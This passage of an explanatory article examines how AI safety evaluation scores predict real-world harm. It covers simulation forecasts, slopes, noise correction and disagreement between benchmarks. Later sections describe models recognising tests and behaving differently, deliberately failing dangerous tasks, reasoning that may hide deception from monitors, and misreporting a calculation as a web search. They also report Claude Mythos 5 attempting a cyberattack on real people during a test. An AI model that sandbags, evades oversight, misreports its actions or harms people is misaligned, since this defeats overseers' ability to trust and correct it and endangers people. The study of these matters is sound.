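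The study covered about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. It also measured forbidden replies, which don't necessarily hurt anyone, rather than harm itself.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used the lines fitted to each model's unsafe answers on difficult prompts. The other assumed that the new model would misbehave at the same rate as the previous one. They registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release and revised them afterwards to make the simulation more realistic, but no one on the team looked at the outcomes until after the revision.

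The simulation correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a forbidden-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the prompts, so they predicted no change.

The simulation did less well at predicting the rates themselves. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were more accurate than a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, so the no-change forecast was already close. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8. It was also more accurate than forecasts based on the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047),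 but Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the prompt-based forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

Across 60 combinations of category and model, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most of this correlation comes from differences between categories, since harassment is always much more common than extremism. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast. A high correlation across categories is therefore weak evidence of how well a method distinguishes one model from another, which is necessary for estimating a slope across models.

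The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations and the errors remained, so they attributed most of the largest ones to differences between the simulated and real environments. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

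Outside researchers can use public conversations instead. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a dataset collected in 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. Neither source helps much with very rare harms, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

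### Slopes from three models

Regressions of real-world harm on evaluation scores are hard to find, partly because developers hold most of the data. Williams and colleagues fitted some, but each uses only three models. They don't report the slopes, but we can approximate them from the published rates. The table gives these slopes with the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Slope on log scales | Forecast from the line | Forecast from the simulation | No-change forecast | Actual rate |
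|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.80 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Harassment | 0.43 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 0.40 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.36 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Hate | 0.16 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | −0.60 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
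| Sexual content | −0.96 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |

A slope of 0.43 means that doubling the share of unsafe test answers goes with about 35 percent more harassment in real use. Six of the eight slopes are positive, as we would expect if the tests measured something relevant. (Extremism has no meaningful slope because the three models had identical test scores.)

Correcting for noise cannot fix slopes like these. If the test scores for sexual content had a reliability of 0.8, the classical correction would change the slope from −0.96 to −1.2, whereas adding GPT-5.4 to the data changes it from −0.96 to about −0.23. The fitted lines can also predict very poorly outside the range of the earlier scores. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the test prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7, about a sixteenth of the actual rate.

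The choice of prompts may add a systematic error. If many of the prompts were taken from one model's failures, that model will look worse on the test than an equally safe model whose failures were not used.

### Noise and shrinkage in the harm rate

Measured harm rates are noisy too, although this noise doesn't bias the slope if it is unrelated to the score. If 5 replies in 100,000 contain a certain kind of misbehaviour, a sample of 200,000 replies will contain about 10 cases, give or take 3.

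Rates also change over time for the same model. In Williams and colleagues' weekly data, the typical variation during one model's deployment was larger than the typical difference between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model). A standard error based only on the number of cases would not account for it.

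Shrinking the harm rates after shrinking the scores flattens the slope of harm on score. Let H = Y + u be the measured harm rate, where u is noise, and let λ_H be the reliability of H. Common-weight shrinkage multiplies each rate's distance from the mean by λ_H. This multiplies the covariance with the score by λ_H, and therefore the slope too.

In the hypothetical example with 20 tasks per model, suppose the average harm rate is 10 per 100,000 conversations and the true rates have a variance of 8. If the analyst grades 125,000 conversations per model, the noise in the harm rates also has a variance of about 8, so λ_H is 0.5. The true slope is 20.

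| | Raw scores | Shrunken scores |
|---|---|---|
| Raw harm rates | 9.1 | 20 |
| Shrunken harm rates | 4.5 | 10 |

If a developer publishes only shrunken harm rates, the analyst can correct the slope by dividing it by the shrinkage weight λ_H, but only if every rate had the same weight. If the weights differ, rates for models with little traffic move further toward the mean than rates for popular models, and no single factor can reverse the shrinkage.

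A correlation needs a correction for noise in both the evaluation score and the harm rate, because noise in either one lowers it. The analyst divides the observed correlation by √(λλ_H), which raises it from 0.34 to 0.71 in the example.

Williams and colleagues smoothed their counts by adding half a case and half a non-case to each, a very mild form of shrinkage that hardly affects a slope in a large sample. But it matters on a logarithmic scale when cases are rare. With 200,000 replies, zero cases become a rate of 0.25 per 100,000 and one case becomes 0.75, so a single case triples the rate. A Poisson regression on the raw counts avoids taking the logarithm of such unstable numbers.

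### Errors that the score and the harm rate share

Noise in the harm rate does bias the slope if it is related to noise in the score, as when both come from the same batch of conversations. The same problem arises if one AI judge grades both and is lenient toward one model's style. The two-sided correction allows for it by subtracting the average covariance of the errors from the numerator:

β = (Cov(H, X) − Cov(u, e)) / (Var(X) − average σ²)

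If the two errors in the example have a correlation of just 0.16, their covariance is 0.05, which raises the covariance of harm and score from 0.20 to 0.25. The naive slope becomes 11.4, and the classical correction gives 25 instead of 20. If the latent property had no link to harm, the same error covariance would still produce a naive slope of 2.3, and the classical correction would raise it to 5.

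The easiest solution is to prevent the shared error by using different transcripts and different judges for the score and the harm rate. Different transcripts remove the shared sampling error. Different judges reduce the shared bias toward particular models, although judges with similar training may still favour the same ones. An analyst could estimate the remaining covariance by having people regrade a sample from both sets of transcripts for every model, then checking whether the judges' errors in the two sets are correlated across models.

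Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, which makes the forecasts comparable with the outcomes. But if a grader always missed one model's deception, the predicted and observed rates would both be too low, and the forecast would still look accurate. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends on the model's written reasoning revealing its intent, and future models' reasoning may not reveal it.

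### When tests of the same harm disagree

A precise score can also measure the wrong thing. BBQ scores, for example, may measure something other than social bias. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that some benchmark scores depend on chains of proxies that are assumed to be valid without justification.

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much five safety benchmarks agree. All five draw their categories of harm from major AI providers' usage policies. They separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer, which includes the AI judge, its instructions and the cutoff for an unsafe answer. They ran 13 open models on all five sets of prompts, then used every scorer to grade every answer.

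The share of answers labelled unsafe depended heavily on the scorer. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own scorer labelled 97 percent of answers unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer labelled about 12 percent of the same answers unsafe. Swapping scorers changed a model's unsafe rate more than swapping prompts did in 8 of the 13 models, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 compared with 0.099, but this evidence is only suggestive.

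Scoring every model equally strictly wouldn't affect the slope, but the scorers and prompts also changed the order of the models, especially in the middle of the ranking. One model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine ranks. An analyst could therefore get a different slope from each benchmark even with unlimited questions.

Agreement between benchmarks depended on the type of harm. For fraud and deception, the rankings from different benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.84. For privacy, the correlation was only 0.29, lower than the average correlation of 0.69 between privacy rankings and rankings for other harms on the same benchmark. A model's privacy ranking thus depended more on the benchmark used than on anything the different privacy tests measured in common. Political campaigning and a category combining hate, harassment and violence showed the same pattern.

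Some of this disagreement may arise because the benchmarks measure different properties, rather than from noise. If two privacy benchmarks measured the same property with independent errors, a correlation of 0.29 would imply a reliability of about 0.29, and the correction would more than triple the slope. But if they measure different properties, neither score needs such a large correction, and the corrected slope would not describe the link between harm and either property.

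A score averaged over several benchmarks can still be hard to interpret. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) audited HELM Safety, which averages five benchmarks, and found that several dimensions predicted the models' answers far better than one did. If only one of those dimensions affects harm, the slope relating harm to the average score depends partly on how many questions measure the others. In three of the datasets, nearly every model passed nearly every item, which left little difference between models to relate to harm.

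### Models that recognise tests

Some models can recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. It classified the simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones, which is an important advantage of building a test from real traffic.

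Evaluation awareness has become common in newer models' safety tests. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties overseers rely on to monitor AI systems were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, in 96 percent of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

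A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic looked for signs of awareness inside the model as well as in its words. Awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Claude models. cheema argues that Anthropic's published results barely estimate how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An analyst would need both estimates to adjust a score.

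Experiments on how awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour have given mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which openly stated awareness had little effect on open models' benchmark behaviour. In other experiments, models were less likely to take covert actions when they reasoned about being tested. Models also scored safer after training on documents that described how evaluations work, even though the models never mentioned a test. Filtering out transcripts in which a model mentions a test would not remove this effect.

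*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that the effect of evaluation awareness depends on what kind of test the model thinks it is taking, so the overall rate of awareness doesn't reliably indicate the size of the error. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that benchmark scores can become optimistic upper bounds on safety.

A model that recognises a test might sometimes behave worse in it than elsewhere, if it believes that no one can get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people during a test at the UK AI Security Institute. In reconstructions, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when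 asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They therefore recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model believes it is in a simulation. Discounting every such failure would make a dangerous model look safe.

### How correcting for noise can make the slope worse

Systematic error can bias the slope in either direction, and a noise correction then makes the biased slope larger. Let b be a model's systematic error, so that

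X = μ + b + e

Repeating the test removes e but not b. If b is unrelated to e, the classical correction gives

corrected slope = Cov(Y, μ + b) / Var(μ + b)

and the naive slope is

naive slope = Cov(Y, μ + b) / (Var(μ + b) + average σ²)

The naive and corrected slopes have the same numerator, but the naive slope has a larger denominator. The correction therefore always moves the slope away from zero, whatever the true slope is.

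Suppose every model in the 20-task example notices the test and deliberately fails half of the dangerous tasks it could pass. Measured differences in pass rate are half as large as the real ones. The covariance with harm falls from 0.2 to 0.1, but the variance of μ + b is only 0.0025, a quarter of the variance of μ (0.010). Lower pass rates also reduce the average noise variance to 0.00925.

| | Slope |
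|---|---|
| True slope | 20 |
| Naive slope with 20 tasks | 8.5 |
| Naive slope with 1,000 tasks | 37 |
| Classical correction | 40 |

The correction removes all the noise, but the corrected slope is still twice the true slope because of systematic error. With 20 tasks, the naive slope is closer to the truth, but only because attenuation offsets part of that error. With more tasks, attenuation shrinks and offsets less of it.

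Weak elicitation, or failing to get a model's best performance, can have the same effect. If poor tools kept every model from completing half the tasks it was capable of, the table would be identical. Some teams in Anthropic's biology exercise reported serious operational problems that may have come from the product and the way it used tools rather than from the model's ability. Attackers who later found better tools might get more out of the same model.

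The slope can have the wrong sign if models with more dangerous tendencies are also so much better at hiding them that b falls by more than one unit for each unit that μ rises. The most dangerous models would then get the safest scores, and correcting for noise would strengthen the false impression that a worse score predicts less harm.

Other systematic errors leave the corrected slope too flat. Contamination, where some models saw the test questions during training, does this if it is unrelated to the models' capability and harm, just as the shared errors reduced the split-half slope from 20 to about 13. But if careless developers are more likely both to train on test questions and to release models with weak safeguards, contamination also adds to the covariance between scores and harm, and the slope could be too steep.

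Estimating b requires information from outside the test. An evaluator can run the same model on realistic conversations, change the cues that reveal a test, or give the model better tools, then measure how much the score changes.

### Users, safeguards and attackers

Even a perfect measure of a model's capability would not measure how dangerous the model is in use. According to Mowshowitz, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Because their latent capability is identical, a test without safeguards would give both the same score, even though their harm rates could be very different. Anthropic says it is standard to run cybersecurity tests without the safeguards that protect its released models.

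For misuse, we can break the number of harmful incidents into four factors:

incidents = requests × share that are harmful × share that get past safeguards × success rate

Capability mainly affects the success rate, while the number of users affects the number of requests. Dividing incidents by requests accounts for a model's popularity, but not for differences in who uses it or how well the developer safeguards it. Suppose an old model's safeguards let through 50 percent of harmful requests, and the model succeeds at 20 percent of those. A new model succeeds at 40 percent of the requests that get through, but its safeguards let through only 20 percent. The share of harmful requests that end in harm falls from 10 percent to 8 percent, even though the new model is more capable.

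Safeguards have improved along with capability. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, reports that the institute's testers took minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for the next. Protection still varied between companies, and the testers found some way past every system's safeguards.

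This pattern can hide the effect of capability. Suppose that with safeguards and users held fixed, ten more points of pass rate would cause 2 more incidents per 100,000 conversations. If models that are ten points more capable also have safeguards that prevent 1.5 of those incidents, the slope across released models is 0.5 per ten points. If the safeguards prevent 3 incidents, the slope is −1. With 20 tasks per model, the naive slope in the second case would be about −0.45, and the classical correction would correctly change it to −1. But a regulator would be wrong to conclude that capability makes models safer, because without the safeguards the more capable models would cause more incidents.

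Controlling for safeguards helps if the analyst can measure them well. The number of hours needed to break through them is one possible measure, but it is noisy, and a noisy control removes only part of their effect. If the most capable models always have the strongest safeguards, there may be too little independent variation to separate the effects of capability and safeguards. Comparing versions of the same model with different safeguards avoids that problem, although the versions may attract different users.

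Attackers also choose between models. Suppose two developers have equally capable models and the same number of incidents. If one strengthens its safeguards and 50 attackers switch to the other, the first developer's incidents might fall by 50 and the second's rise by 50. Comparing the two would then show a gap of 100 incidents, although the total had not changed. The regression assumes that a model's harm doesn't depend on other models' safeguards, but in this case it partly does.

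Deployment simulation removes one of these influences by having different models respond to the same conversations, so any difference in their misbehaviour can't come from differences in users' earlier requests. But Williams and colleagues simulated only the next reply, so they didn't measure how attackers would adapt to a new model or how many new attackers it would attract.
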